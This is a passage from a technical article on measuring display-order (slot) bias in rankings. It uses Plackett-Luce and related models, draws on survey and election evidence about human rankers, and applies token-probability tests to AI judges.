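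Drift and stage-specific slot effects need a longer table, because the covariates change as the ranking proceeds. The table treats each stage as a separate choice, with one row for every response still available, so a ranking of nine responses becomes 44 rows. Any program for conditional logit models can then fit the data. Models with Benter's exponents or slot effects that scale with utility contain products of unknown parameters, so they require a general-purpose optimiser or a Bayesian sampler, and the likelihood is no longer guaranteed to have a single peak.

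## Testing whether the model describes the rankings

A fitting program returns slot effects for any set of rankings, even if the ranker never read the responses. An analyst can check the model's assumptions one at a time, starting with a test that doesn't require fitting the model.

### Whether display order matters at all

The analyst first rewrites each ranking by replacing each output with the number of the slot where it was displayed. If the list shows C, A, B and the ranker returns A, B, C, the slot ranking is 2-3-1, because A was in slot 2, B in slot 3 and C in slot 1. A ranker who copies the display order always produces 1-2-3.

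Suppose the experimenter shuffles every list and display order has no influence on the answer. Whatever ranking of the responses comes back, each of the $K!$ display orders turns it into a different slot ranking, and every display order was equally likely. All $K!$ slot rankings are therefore equally likely, even if the responses differ greatly in quality. Atsusaka (2024), in *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, checks this with Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

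$$\chi^2 = \sum_{m=1}^{K!} \frac{(O_m - N/K!)^2}{N/K!}$$

Here $N$ is the number of rankings and $O_m$ is the number with slot ranking $m$. If display order doesn't matter, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with $K!-1$ degrees of freedom. The test doesn't assume Plackett-Luce, so a wrong model of quality can't cause a rejection.

The test becomes impractical beyond five or six responses, as Atsusaka notes, because there are too many possible slot rankings. A common rule of thumb asks for at least five expected observations of each, which means 120 lists of four responses, 600 of five or 3,600 of six. For longer lists, the analyst can compare the average rank $\bar R_k$ of the responses shown in each slot, using a statistic that *Analysis of Ranked Response Data* applies to items:

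$$Q = \frac{12N}{K(K+1)} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\bar R_k - \frac{K+1}{2}\right)^2$$

This test has only $K-1$ degrees of freedom and can be more sensitive than the full test, even for short lists. For example, if three responses are equally good and slot 1 multiplies a response's weight by 1.5, it needs about 160 lists for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the 5% level, while the full test needs about 210. However, it misses patterns that cancel out. If half the rankers copy the display order and half reverse it, every slot has the same average rank.

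Both tests assume that the lists are independent, but repeated lists from a Williams square are not. For such lists, the analyst can keep the rankings of the responses fixed, redraw the display orders many times using the original procedure, and count how often the statistic is as large as the one observed.

A rejection shows that the ranking depends on display order, but not how. The model may be responding to letters rather than slots, because many prompts label the responses with letters, and a shuffle changes both a response's letter and its slot. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by moving options that keep their letters, and then reassigning the letters while the options stay in place.

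### Telling slot effects from copying

The simplest alternative to a slot effect is that the ranker sometimes copies the order of the list. The table gives the probability of each ranking of the slots when three responses are equally good.

| Slot ranking | No bias | Slot 1 × 1.5 | 10% copying | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.250 | 0.293 |
| 1-3-2 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.150 | 0.193 |
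| 2-1-3 | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| 2-3-1 | 0.167 | 0.114 | 0.150 | 0.103 |
| 3-1-2 | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| 3-2-1 | 0.167 | 0.114 | 0.150 | 0.103 |

The slot effect makes 1-2-3 and 1-3-2 equally likely, so seeing more 1-2-3 than 1-3-2 suggests copying. It isn't proof, since an advantage of slot 2 over slot 3 would have the same result. But slot effects strong enough to make 1-2-3 very common would also make similar rankings, such as 2-1-3, fairly common, whereas copying makes only 1-2-3 more common.

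Atsusaka and Kim (2025), in *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, treat survey rankings as a mixture of genuine answers and answers that follow a pattern whatever the items are. If the slot model describes the genuine answers, the probability of ranking $r$ under display order $d$ is

$$P(r \mid d) = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{slot}}(r \mid d) + \pi\,\kappa_{m(r,d)}$$

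Here $\pi$ is the share of pattern rankings, $m(r,d)$ is the slot ranking, and $\kappa_m$ is the share of pattern rankings that follow pattern $m$. The analyst should allow only a few patterns, such as the display order and its reverse, because a free $\kappa$ for every pattern could reproduce any distribution of slot rankings. To test for copying, the analyst compares the fit with and without the pattern part. The usual chi-squared reference is wrong here because $\pi = 0$ is at the edge of the permitted range. Simulating data from the slot model is safer, since it shows how much the pattern part improves the fit by chance.

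The online appendix to *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences* reports a survey in which 540 people ranked three deliberately blank options, and 67.8% answered 1-2-3. A Plackett-Luce model fitted to the slots predicts only about 55% for that answer, more than 22% for 2-1-3, which 10.7% of people chose, and less than 2% for 3-2-1, which 6.3% chose. Its chi-squared statistic is about 150 with three degrees of freedom. A simpler model, in which 61% of people copy the listed order and the rest answer at random, has one parameter instead of two and reduces the statistic to about 30 with four degrees of freedom. It still underestimates 2-1-3, but copying explains most of the data.

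When the responses do differ in quality, an extra question can help to estimate $\pi$. Atsusaka and Kim add an "anchor" question with a known correct ranking and shuffle its items. A pattern answer is then correct with probability $1/K!$. If a share $c$ of all answers is correct, and everyone who reads the question gets it right, then

$$\pi = 1 - \frac{c - 1/K!}{1 - 1/K!}$$

In their survey, 69.7% of 1,082 people correctly ordered four communities from the smallest (household) to the largest (state), which gives $\pi = 31.6\%$. However, 10.8% gave the reverse order, far more than gave any other wrong answer, so many of these people may have misread the direction. Counting the reverse as correct lowers the estimate to about 21%. For AI judges, a suitable anchor would be four versions of one answer with zero, one, two and three planted errors. The estimate applies to the main question only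 if the ranker follows patterns as often there as on the anchor.

Another check is to show the ranker two lists in independently shuffled orders and count how often it ranks the slots the same way both times. With three equally good responses, this happens 16.7% of the time without bias and 17.7% of the time with the slot effect in the table. If, in addition to the slot effect, one ranker in ten copies both lists, the rate rises to 25.9%.

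### Comparing the first stage with later ones

To test whether slot effects are the same at every stage of the ranking, the analyst fits a separate set of slot effects for all stages after the first and lets the weight on the utilities differ at those stages. These changes add $K$ parameters, so the analyst compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom.

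Simple percentages can mislead here because they also depend on how much the responses differ in quality. If three responses are equally good and slot 1 has a constant factor of 1.5, a response in slot 1 that misses first place comes second 60% of the time. If the factor rose to 3 at the second stage, it would come second 75% of the time. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the constant factor gives only 57%, because a response that fails to win from a favoured slot is more likely to be weak. A fitted model accounts for these differences in quality, and its estimates for the later stages show whether a tired ranker is following the listed order or choosing at random.

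Copying can also make slot effects seem to change. In the last column of the earlier table, the responses in slots 2 and 3 win equally often, but once slot 1 has won, slot 2 beats slot 3 about 60% of the time. The analyst should therefore test for copying first and keep the pattern part in the model if necessary.

### Removing a response

*Choosing to Rank* (2018) notes that repeated choice under the independence of irrelevant alternatives produces exactly the Plackett-Luce model. So if the odds of choosing A over B change when C is no longer on the list, that is evidence against the model, whatever its weights.

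The experimenter shows the ranker some lists with A, B and C and others with only A and B. Removing C can change the slots of A and B, so both sets of lists need balanced display orders. In the running example, A has twice the weight of B, and slot 1 multiplies a weight by 1.5. When the list contains only A and B, the odds of A over B are 3 if A comes first and 4/3 if B does. Averaging the logarithms of these odds gives log 2, the true difference in utility. The average over all six orders of A, B and C is also log 2, provided that the analyst counts how often A ranks above B rather than how often A ranks first.

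Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, designed such a test for a model that returns a probability for each option. Its answers vary between identical calls, so some change in the odds would occur even if the added option had no effect. They therefore ran each set of options twice and calculated

$$y = (\Delta L)^2 - \frac{n_3^2 + n_2^2}{2}$$

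Here $\Delta L$ is the change in the log-odds when the third option is added, $n_3$ is the difference between the two runs with three options, and $n_2$ is the difference between the two runs with two options. On average, the subtracted term equals the part of $(\Delta L)^2$ that comes from random variation, so the average of $y$ estimates the square of the true change.

Adding a near-copy of an answer makes the test more demanding. If B′, a reworded version of B, is added to A and B, the odds of A over B stay at 2 under Plackett-Luce. A ranker who treats B and B′ as the same answer would split B's share between them, doubling the odds of A over B to 4. The odds for the hosted model of Rajput and colleagues fell between these predictions.

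A language model's rankings are not guaranteed to pass this test. Teng and colleagues prove that if a rule gives every option a positive probability, ignores display order and satisfies Luce's axiom, then it must score each option independently of the others. A listwise judge receives all the responses together, so its assessment of one may depend on the others. If its rankings fail the test, the estimated weights describe only the lists it was given, and the analyst shouldn't combine lists that contain different sets of responses.

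### Testing slot against quality

A constant slot effect multiplies every weight by the same factor. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) studies a more flexible version of Luce's model, in which framing an item adds an amount to its weight, and that amount can differ between items. Suppose slot 1 is the frame and A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1. Multiplying by 1.5 adds 2, 1 and 0.5 to these weights. If the slot instead added 1 to each weight, the factors would be 1.25, 1.5 and 2, and the worst response would gain the most in proportion to its weight.

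To test whether the effect of slot depends on response quality, the analyst adds an interaction between slot and a measure of quality to the model. The measure has to come from outside the rankings, because a response that ranked well because of its slot would otherwise be counted as a good one. The model fails the test if, for example, slot 1 helps weak responses much more than strong ones.

This test is worth running even if the slot rankings look uniform. In the earlier example, the ranker's careless reading of slot 3 hurts the best response and helps the worst, and the two effects nearly cancel. Over shuffled lists, the response in slot 3 therefore wins 32.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% without bias.

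### Mollica and Tardella's diagnostics

The tests so far look for particular failures. Mollica and Tardella (2022), in *Remarkable properties for diagnostics and inference of ranking data modelling*, developed two statistics for the overall fit of the Extended Plackett-Luce model. One checks the independence of irrelevant alternatives without new lists, using the fact that each stage of a ranking removes a response:

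$$X^2_{\text{IIA}} = \sum_{t=1}^{K-1} \sum_{i<j} \frac{(\tau_{ijt} - \tau^*_{ijt})^2}{\tau^*_{ijt}}, \qquad \tau^*_{ijt} = N_{ijt}\,\frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

Responses $i$ and $j$ are both still available at stage $t$ in $N_{ijt}$ rankings, and the ranker chooses $i$ before $j$ in $\tau_{ijt}$ of them. The expected number, $\tau^*_{ijt}$, ignores display order, so for a model with slot effects the analyst can replace it with the sum of the model's probabilities that $i$ beats $j$ in those rankings. The statistic requires fewer resources than an actual removal test but is less direct, because a response that the ranker has already placed may still be on the page.

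The other statistic, $T_m$, uses a property that Mollica and Tardella proved for the extended model: the more likely a response is to be chosen at the first stage, the less likely it is to be left until the last. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 and best first as the reference order, A, B and C come first with probabilities 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143, and last with probabilities 0.105, 0.286 and 0.610. Let $f_i$ be response $i$'s position when the responses are sorted by how often they receive rank $j$, and $g_i$ its position when they are sorted by how often they receive rank $j'$. If the ranker fills rank $j$ first and rank $j'$ last, the two positions should add up to $K+1$:

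$$T_{jj'} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} |f_i + g_i - (K+1)|, \qquad T_m = \min_{j<j'} T_{jj'}$$

The minimum is there because the analyst doesn't know which ranks the ranker fills first and last.

Neither statistic has a known reference distribution, so Mollica and Tardella simulated 1,000 data sets from the fitted model and counted how many gave a value at least as large as the real data did. They tried both statistics on simulated rankings of 5 to 40 items, alongside more familiar measures of fit. With up to 20 items, all of the statistics rejected a true model less than 5% of the time. With 40 items, only $T_m$ did not reject a true model too often, but it was generally the worst at detecting a false model. An ordinary comparison of how often each item received each rank was the best at this. $X^2_{\text{IIA}}$ did about as well against some alternative models when there were many items and rankings.

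A rejection may also mean that the rankers disagree with each other. For 143 graduates who ranked ten occupations by prestige, $X^2_{\text{IIA}}$ gave a p-value of 0.025. When Mollica and Tardella split the graduates into two groups with nearly opposite reference orders, the p-values rose to 0.416 and 0.603, although two other measures still rejected the model for the larger group. An analyst who has pooled several judges should fit the model to each judge separately before concluding that the Plackett-Luce form is wrong.

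### Models to try after a failure

If many rankings resemble the display order without copying it exactly, a Mallows model may fit better. Besides the usual term for pairs reversed relative to a consensus $r_0$, it can include one for pairs reversed relative to the display order $d$:

$$P(r \mid d) \propto e^{-\lambda D(r, r_0) - \mu D(r, d)}$$

$D$ counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Suppose the consensus is A, B, C, and a ranking's probability halves for each pair it reverses relative to the consensus. Without the display term, P(A, B, C) is 0.381. If each pair reversed relative to the display order also multiplies the probability by 2/3, P(A, B, C) is 0.519 when the list shows A, B, C and 0.324 when it shows C, A, B.

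For two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model with home advantage. For longer lists, it still has only one parameter for position bias, because the bias is the same for every pair, however far apart the two responses are. But it assumes equal gaps between neighbouring responses in the consensus ranking, so it can't represent a best response that is much better than two others of similar quality. The normalising constant also has no simple form, so computing it means summing all $K!$ terms for each display order.

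A ranker who reads responses one by one may place each among those already read. The repeated insertion model, which Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter introduced in 2004, describes this process. If the response in slot $k$ enters at place $j_k$ among the first $k$ responses, the ranking has probability

$$P(r \mid d) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k(j_k)$$

For the display order C, A, B, the ranker starts with C, inserts A at place 1 and then B at place 2, so P(A, B, C) = $p_2(1)\,p_3(2)$. A ranker who copies the display order inserts each response at the bottom. Pérez (2026) shows in *Conditional independence and graphical models for rankings* that the model has $K(K-1)/2$ free parameters and amounts to assuming that the insertions are independent. An analyst can test this assumption by cross-tabulating the places at which the responses from two slots were inserted.

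In this form, the insertion probabilities depend only on the slot, not on quality. *Learning Distributions over Permutations and Rankings with Factorized Representations* (2025) describes Lu and Boutilier's generalised model, in which each insertion can depend on earlier ones. A simple way to include quality is to have the ranker compare each new response with those already placed, from the worst upwards, until the new response loses. Turner and colleagues mention a related model, available in the R package Rankcluster, that assumes each comparison has a fixed probability of agreeing with a typical ranking.

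Insertion can produce position bias even if position doesn't affect any individual comparison. Suppose the ranker compares responses A, B and C using Bradley-Terry probabilities with weights of 4, 2 and 1. If the responses are presented in the order A, B, C, the ranker returns A, B, C when B loses to A and C loses to B, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.444. If they are presented in the order C, A, B, the ranker returns A, B, C only when A beats C, B beats C and B loses to A, which has probability 4/5 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.356.

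A ranker may also stop reading once a response seems good enough. *The Complexity of Shelflisting* (2016) includes this "satisficing" rule, which goes back to Herbert Simon, among the ways in which shoppers choose from a list. Let $a_k$ be the probability that the response in slot $k$ is good enough. If the ranker takes the last response whenever all the earlier ones fail, then

$$P(\text{slot } k \text{ chosen}) = a_k \prod_{l<k} (1 - a_l) \quad \text{for } k < K$$

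Suppose responses A, B and C are good enough with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. A wins with probability 0.8 from slot 1, but only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from slot 2 behind C. The ranker can complete the ranking by searching the remaining responses again. To test this model, the experimenter can replace the last response with a much better one. The chance that slot 1 wins should stay the same under this model but fall under Plackett-Luce, with or without slot effects.

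### Comparing models on held-out rankings

The likelihood-ratio tests above compare a model with an extension of it, but Plackett-Luce isn't a special case of the Mallows or insertion models. To compare these models, the analyst can fit each to part of the data and calculate the average log-probability it gives to the remaining rankings. Extra parameters that only fit noise lower this score.

How to divide the data depends on what the utilities describe. If each utility belongs to a system that answers every prompt, the analyst should hold out whole prompts. If each text has its own utility, the fitted model has no utilities for the texts in a new prompt, so the analyst should hold out some of the display orders for each prompt instead.

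The held-out set also has to be large. With three equally good responses and a factor of 1.5 for slot 1, the true model's log-likelihood is only 0.031 higher per list, on average, than that of uniform guessing. Over 100 lists, the expected difference is 3.1 with a standard deviation of 2.4, so uniform guessing will sometimes score higher. Over 1,000 lists, it is 31 with a standard deviation of about 8. As with the slot effects, resampling whole prompts gives a standard error for the difference between two models.

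## What display order does to human rankers

Most research on how display order affects people comes from elections and surveys where they choose one option. The best evidence on whole rankings comes from ranked-choice elections, where voters put several candidates in order.

### Voters who ranked shuffled ballots

Before the elections of November 2022, Atsusaka surveyed 258 people in Oakland, who ranked ten candidates for mayor, and 354 people in Alaska, who ranked four candidates for the US House and four for the Senate. The survey shuffled the candidates for each person. Atsusaka estimated how each position in the list changed each candidate's average rank and the chance that people ranked the candidate at all. Of the 264 estimates, 24 were statistically significant, more than the 13 or so expected by chance, but they showed almost no consistent pattern.

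Tests on one candidate at a time are weak. In Oakland, only about 26 people saw a given candidate in a given slot. If the ten candidates were equally popular and slot 1 multiplied a candidate's weight by 1.5, that candidate's average rank would improve by about one place. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.6, so most of the tests would miss this effect. In Alaska, the same slot effect would improve the average rank by 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.14, so the tests should have detected it for most candidates. The slot effects there were therefore probably smaller than log 1.5. A slot model would give more precise estimates from the same answers because it pools the candidates. The standard error of the difference between two slot effects would be about 0.1 in each race, by the formula given earlier.

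Each Alaska respondent ranked the candidates in each race twice, once in a question that required a full ranking and once in a question that allowed them to leave candidates out. Each question shuffled the list separately. Anyone who ranks the candidates the same way both times must give a different slot ranking (the ranks listed in display order) when the display order changes. Yet 31% of respondents gave the same slot ranking twice for the House and 37% did so for the Senate, although only 3% and 1.6% had seen the same order twice. If respondents who weren't pattern ranking matched only by chance, one time in 24, then about 28% were pattern ranking for the House and 34% for the Senate.

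These two results are compatible because the patterns partly cancel out. Copying the list helps slot 1 and reversing it helps slot 4. Other people drew zigzags or bent lines across the grid of ranks. Even if 10% of people copied the list and nobody used another pattern, candidates in slot 1 would have an average rank only 0.2 better than candidates in the other slots, a difference the tests would usually miss.

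Real voters copied the display order much less. Alaska rotated the candidates between districts, producing four display orders. For each order, Atsusaka compared how often voters submitted exactly that ranking in the districts that used it and in the rest. Among voters who ranked all four Senate candidates, the differences were 0.6, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.2 percentage points. If a fixed share of voters copied whatever list they received, these differences should be similar. Their spread suggests that the districts differed politically, or that voters were more likely to copy a list that was already close to their preferences.

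Someone who ranks chatbot answers all day is probably more like a survey respondent than like a voter who has gone to the polls and ranked every candidate. The survey figures are therefore the safer guide for people who collect rankings of chatbot answers.

### Why shuffling does not remove random answers

In *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, Atsusaka and Kim asked Americans to rank their political party, race, gender and religion by importance to their identity. As explained earlier, their anchor question implies that 21 to 32% of people answered at random. Random answers here include any that follow a pattern regardless of the items.

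Suppose that 30% of rankers in the running example, where A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, copy the display order. If every list shows C, A, B, then C comes first in 0.7 × 1/7 + 0.3 = 40% of rankings. A also comes first in 0.7 × 4/7 = 40%, so the best and worst responses appear equally good. Shuffling the lists splits the copied first places evenly among the three responses, so A, B and C come first in 50%, 30% and 20% of rankings. The order is now right, but A comes first 2.5 times as often as C instead of 4 times.

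The same happens to average ranks. If a share $\pi$ of answers is random and a response's average rank among the genuine answers is $R$, the average in shuffled data is

$$\bar R = (1-\pi)\,R + \pi\,\frac{K+1}{2}$$

The last fraction is the average rank when people are indifferent. Collecting more rankings makes $\bar R$ more precise but brings it no closer to $R$. An analyst who knows $\pi$ from an anchor question can solve for $R$. When Atsusaka and Kim did this, the average rank changed from 3.00 to 3.27 for party and from 1.95 to 1.64 for gender. The average ranks of race and religion hardly changed because both were already close to 2.5. They also fitted a Plackett-Luce model that predicts rankings from people's characteristics. After correction, the difference between the most liberal and the most conservative people in the probability of giving one common ranking grew from 0.157 to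 0.246.

Whether the correction is right depends on why some people answered at random. The corrected figures describe the people who gave genuine answers. They also describe everyone if those who answered at random would have answered like the rest had they paid attention. But if those people were indifferent, the uncorrected figures describe the whole population, as Atsusaka and Kim point out.

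People who rank model outputs may well be indifferent between them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many judgments used to train language models do not express a preference. They looked at pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated from 1 to 100, and in 19.9% of the pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same greeting three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Someone who has to rank four such greetings has little basis for doing so except the order in which they appear. People in Atsusaka and Kim's other survey faced the same problem when they ranked three blank options, and two thirds of them ranked the options in the order shown.

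Only some of the random answers show up in the slot rankings. In the identity question, 8.8% of people ranked the slots 1-2-3-4 and 6.7% ranked them 4-3-2-1. Each figure would be 4.2% if display order had no effect. If copying and reversing were the only patterns, about 5% of people copied the list and 3% reversed it. Together, these are far below the 21 to 32% estimated from the anchor question. The remaining random answers must have been spread over so many slot rankings that they look like noise, which no slot term can capture.

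An anchor question can detect random answers if people treat it like the main question. Atsusaka and Kim advise placing it directly before or after the main question and giving it a similar topic and length and the same number of items. It needs to estimate only the share of random answers, not who gave them. The more common practice of deleting everyone who fails an attention check assumes that the same people are careless throughout, but in Atsusaka and Kim's survey the results of two attention checks had a correlation of only 0.25.

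### Taking a cue or stopping early

The same advantage for slot 1 can arise in different ways. Däubler and Rudolph (2020), in *Cue-Taking, Satisficing, or Both?*, tried to separate two of them using three elections in Bavaria, where voters choose one candidate from a party's regional list. Candidates who also run in a local district do not appear on the list in that district, so everyone below them moves up one slot. This let Däubler and Rudolph compare the same candidate in different slots.

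| Move | Change in log vote share | Votes multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 2 to 1 | 1.46 | 4.3 |
| Slot 3 to 2 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Up one from slots 4–6 | 0.22 | 1.25 |
| Up one from slots 7–10 | 0.14 | 1.15 |
| Up one from slots 11–15 | 0.13 | 1.14 |

One explanation is that voters take the slot itself as a cue, for example because they believe that the party puts its best people at the top. Another is satisficing, or stopping at the first candidate who is good enough. The slot then affects whether they consider a candidate but not what they think of the candidate. Däubler and Rudolph also describe a hybrid, in which voters read downwards and are easier to please near the top. In the notation used here, a voter who reaches candidate $i$ in slot $k$ accepts with probability

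$$a_{ik} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\nu - u_i - \beta_k}}$$

where $\nu$ is the voter's standard. Setting every $\beta_k$ to zero gives pure satisficing.

Taking a cue fits the constant slot model well because it adds the same $\beta_k$ to a response's utility whatever else is in the list. Satisficing fits poorly because its slot effects change with the quality of the responses. Suppose three responses are equally good and the ranker finds each acceptable with probability 0.5. Slot 1 then wins 50% of the time and slot 2 wins 25%, a ratio of 2. If all three responses improve and the probability rises to 0.8, slot 1 wins 80% of the time and slot 2 wins 16%, a ratio of 5. In a fitted slot model, the estimated advantage of slot 1 over slot 2 would grow from log 2 to log 5, although the ranker reads in the same way. An analyst can check for this change by letting the slot effects vary with the average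 quality of the list, measured separately from the rankings.

| Mechanism | Slot effect as the whole list improves | Responses that affect the choice of slot $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cue added to utility | Stays the same | All |
| Satisficing | Grows | Slot $k$ and those above it |
| Hybrid | Grows | Slot $k$ and those above it |

The Bavarian results count against both a pure slot effect and pure satisficing. A candidate who moved from slot 3 to slot 2 gained 68% when the leader of the list was missing, but only 20% when the candidate in slot 2 was missing. If voters looked only at slots, the gain would have been the same in both cases. If they were purely satisficing, removing the leader should have multiplied every remaining candidate's votes by the same factor, but the candidate who moved up to slot 1 gained far more than the others. Däubler and Rudolph therefore favour the hybrid.

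However, the ordinary slot model, in which voters compare all the candidates and add something for the slot, also predicts both results. Only in this model can candidates lower on the list affect those above them. When an incumbent further down was missing, the log vote share of the candidate at the top changed by 0.004, with a standard error of 0.023. If that incumbent would have received 3% of the votes, the slot model predicts a change of 0.03, which is little more than one standard error from the observed change, so we can't tell from this evidence which model is right.

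The effect sizes in the table should not carry over to model outputs, because a Bavarian party chooses the order of its list, so the top slot is informative. Elections that rotate the order of candidates are a closer comparison. In races for California city councils and school boards, Meredith and Salant found that the candidate listed first gained mainly at the expense of those in the middle, who were two to three percentage points less likely to win than they would have been without order effects. Campbell and Erdem likewise found that people picked the middle slot less often, both as the best and as the worst. For human rankers, estimating a separate effect for each slot is therefore safer than assuming that the effect changes linearly from top to bottom. Meredith and Salant also found that being first helped stronger candidates more, which is a reason to test whether slot effects depend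 on quality.

### People judging model outputs

A limited search found no study that estimated slot effects from people's rankings of three or more model outputs. The closest evidence comes from pairs and from a study that used lists of three.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five people compare each pair of responses on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. They then averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result, which could produce a tie. Response 2 came out ahead in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. The difference of 5.1 points is thus a difference between two shares of tasks, after averaging. If the responses in the two slots were equally good overall, it would correspond to a slot effect of about

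$$\ln\frac{41.6}{36.5} \approx 0.13$$

in favour of slot 2, with a standard error of about 0.02. A person with this slot effect would choose the second of two equally good responses 53% of the time. The conversion is rough. Averaging three people exaggerates a small bias that they share, while large differences in quality between the responses hide part of it.

Wang and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often. Response 2 was rated "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%, a log ratio of 0.22. For stronger preferences, the shares were 23.1% and 21.7%, a log ratio of 0.06. If Response 2 had generally been better, its lead should have been largest among the strong preferences. Its larger lead among slight preferences suggests instead that people who saw little difference but had to choose may have leaned towards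 the response they had read last. However, the helpfulness scores that people gave each response favoured Response 2 by a similar margin. Shuffling the two responses would have shown which explanation was right.

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports that its human annotators showed no significant preference for any position, whereas GPT-4o tended to prefer later responses. It gives no estimate or test result, so a small effect could have gone undetected. The procedure would have limited the effect of any position bias anyway. Each prompt had five responses, grouped into five overlapping sets of three neighbours, which is possible only if the sequence wraps around. If annotators saw each set in sequence, every response appeared once in each position. The 29 annotators were professionals who scored every response before comparing it with others, and they completed about 40 sets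 in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. People working at that pace are less likely to submit the displayed order as their ranking than people filling in an online survey.

Position bias can be measured more directly when the same text appears twice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from people who saw up to four answers to their own prompts. In 44 cases, two or three of the answers were identical. Identical answers differ only in their slots, so any consistent difference between their scores would be position bias. But 44 cases are too few to detect a small effect, because the answer in one slot would have to score higher in about two thirds of them to stand out from chance.

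An experimenter can plant duplicate outputs in the list. If the copies are in slots $a$ and $b$, their utilities cancel, and the log-odds that the copy in slot $a$ ranks higher are $\beta_a - \beta_b$, with no need for a model of quality. People will notice if duplicates appear often, though, and someone who recognises one may rank the copies in the order shown just to get past them.

The PRISM ratings also show that people's judgments of answers in the same list are not independent. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analysed 7,990 of these lists and, after adjusting for each model's average score, found correlations of 0.27 to 0.50 between the ratings of answers from related models, compared with 0.14 for unrelated ones. A person who likes one answer tends to like answers from related models too, which the Plackett-Luce model does not allow for. When lists are shuffled, this correlation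 does not favour any particular slot, but the estimated utilities may depend on which models appear together.

### A slot model for people, and what the interface should log

Across the surveys, around a quarter to a third of respondents ignore the items when answering, and the rest show small slot effects or none. Campbell and Erdem similarly estimate that 27% of people answered by position alone. A model with only slot effects would describe such data badly. In the earlier example of 10% copying, fitting this model would give slot 1 a multiplier of about 1.33 on a response's chances, even though nobody who read the responses was biased.

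For human rankings, the mixture of genuine and pattern answers described earlier is therefore the better starting point, with a constant effect for each slot in the genuine part. The pattern part should include copying the displayed order, reversing it and ranking at random. Rankings alone can hardly distinguish random answers from genuine answers with small differences in utility, so the analyst should use an anchor question to estimate the share of random answers. If each person ranks many lists, the analyst can let the shares vary between people, but should not assume that anyone is always careful or always careless. For trained annotators, the pattern share may be close to zero, and constant slot effects may be enough.

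The interface affects how easily a person can copy the display order. Atsusaka and Kim illustrate what the answer 1-2-3-4 looks like in several common formats. In a grid, the person has to click along a diagonal, and with number boxes they have to type 1, 2, 3, 4 down the page. With drag and drop, they only have to submit the list unchanged, so the final ranking looks the same whether they agreed with the starting order or ignored the task.

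Logging drags makes it easier to distinguish people who copy the display order from those who agree with it. When four responses are shuffled, they will already be in a careful ranker's preferred order in one of 24 lists on average, or 4.2%, however much they differ in quality. If people submit 12% of lists untouched, about 8% of all lists are probably copies. A better design starts with an empty ranking and makes people move every response into it, so that copying takes as much effort as any other answer.

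The log should record the starting order as it appeared on that person's screen, because a phone may stack responses that a computer shows side by side. It should also record the time of every click and drag, including changes of mind. Dragging a response can move others to new slots, and a model with slot effects at each stage requires the position of each response at that moment. The sequence of moves also shows directly whether people placed the best response first, the worst first or something else. Mollica and Tardella, and also Johnson and colleagues, did not have this record when they estimated reference orders from finished rankings.

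Finally, the interface should log which responses the person opened or scrolled into view, and for how long. If people often stop before the last slot once they have found a good response, the log will show evidence of satisficing that the ranking alone cannot. A person cannot have judged a response that never appeared on their screen, so the analyst may prefer to treat it as unranked.

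## What display order does to AI judges

A person's finished ranking rarely shows the order in which they filled the places. A language model's answer is better evidence of that order, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. When a prompt asks a listwise judge for only the labels of the responses, best first, the judge picks the first label from all of them, the second from those left, and so on. These picks are the stages of a multistage model, and the prompt has fixed the reference order (the order in which the places are filled).

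If the judge has to write a rank beside each response in list order, it chooses a rank for slot 1, then one for slot 2, and so on. Neither Plackett-Luce nor its extended version describes this process, because each stage in those models assigns a response to a given rank.

### A prediction about token probabilities

Where an analyst can read the token probabilities, Plackett-Luce makes an exact prediction about them. Let $p_1(i)$ be the probability that the model writes the label of response $i$ first, and $p_2(i \mid w)$ the probability that it writes $i$ second after writing $w$ first. Then

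$$p_2(i \mid w) = \frac{p_1(i)}{1 - p_1(w)}$$

Each later choice has to follow the first-choice probabilities, renormalised over the responses that remain.

Suppose the list shows C, A, B, the weights of A, B and C are 4, 2 and 1 as before, and slot 1 multiplies an output's weight by 1.5. The model writes A first with probability 0.533, B with 0.267 and C with 0.2. After A, it should write B with probability 0.267/0.467 = 0.571 and C with probability 0.429.

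The prediction holds for any constant slot effects, because they enter both stages in the same way. The analyst can therefore test it without estimating them. For two remaining responses $i$ and $j$, the quantity to compute is

$$D = \ln\frac{p_2(i \mid w)}{p_2(j \mid w)} - \ln\frac{p_1(i)}{p_1(j)}$$

| Model | Predicted $D$ |
|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, with or without constant slot effects | 0 |
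| Benter's exponent on the utilities | $(\alpha_2 - 1)(u_i - u_j)$ |
| Slot effects that change by stage | $(\beta_{2,d(i)} - \beta_{1,d(i)}) - (\beta_{2,d(j)} - \beta_{1,d(j)})$ |
| Drift | $\gamma$ if $i$ stands directly after $w$, $-\gamma$ if $j$ does |

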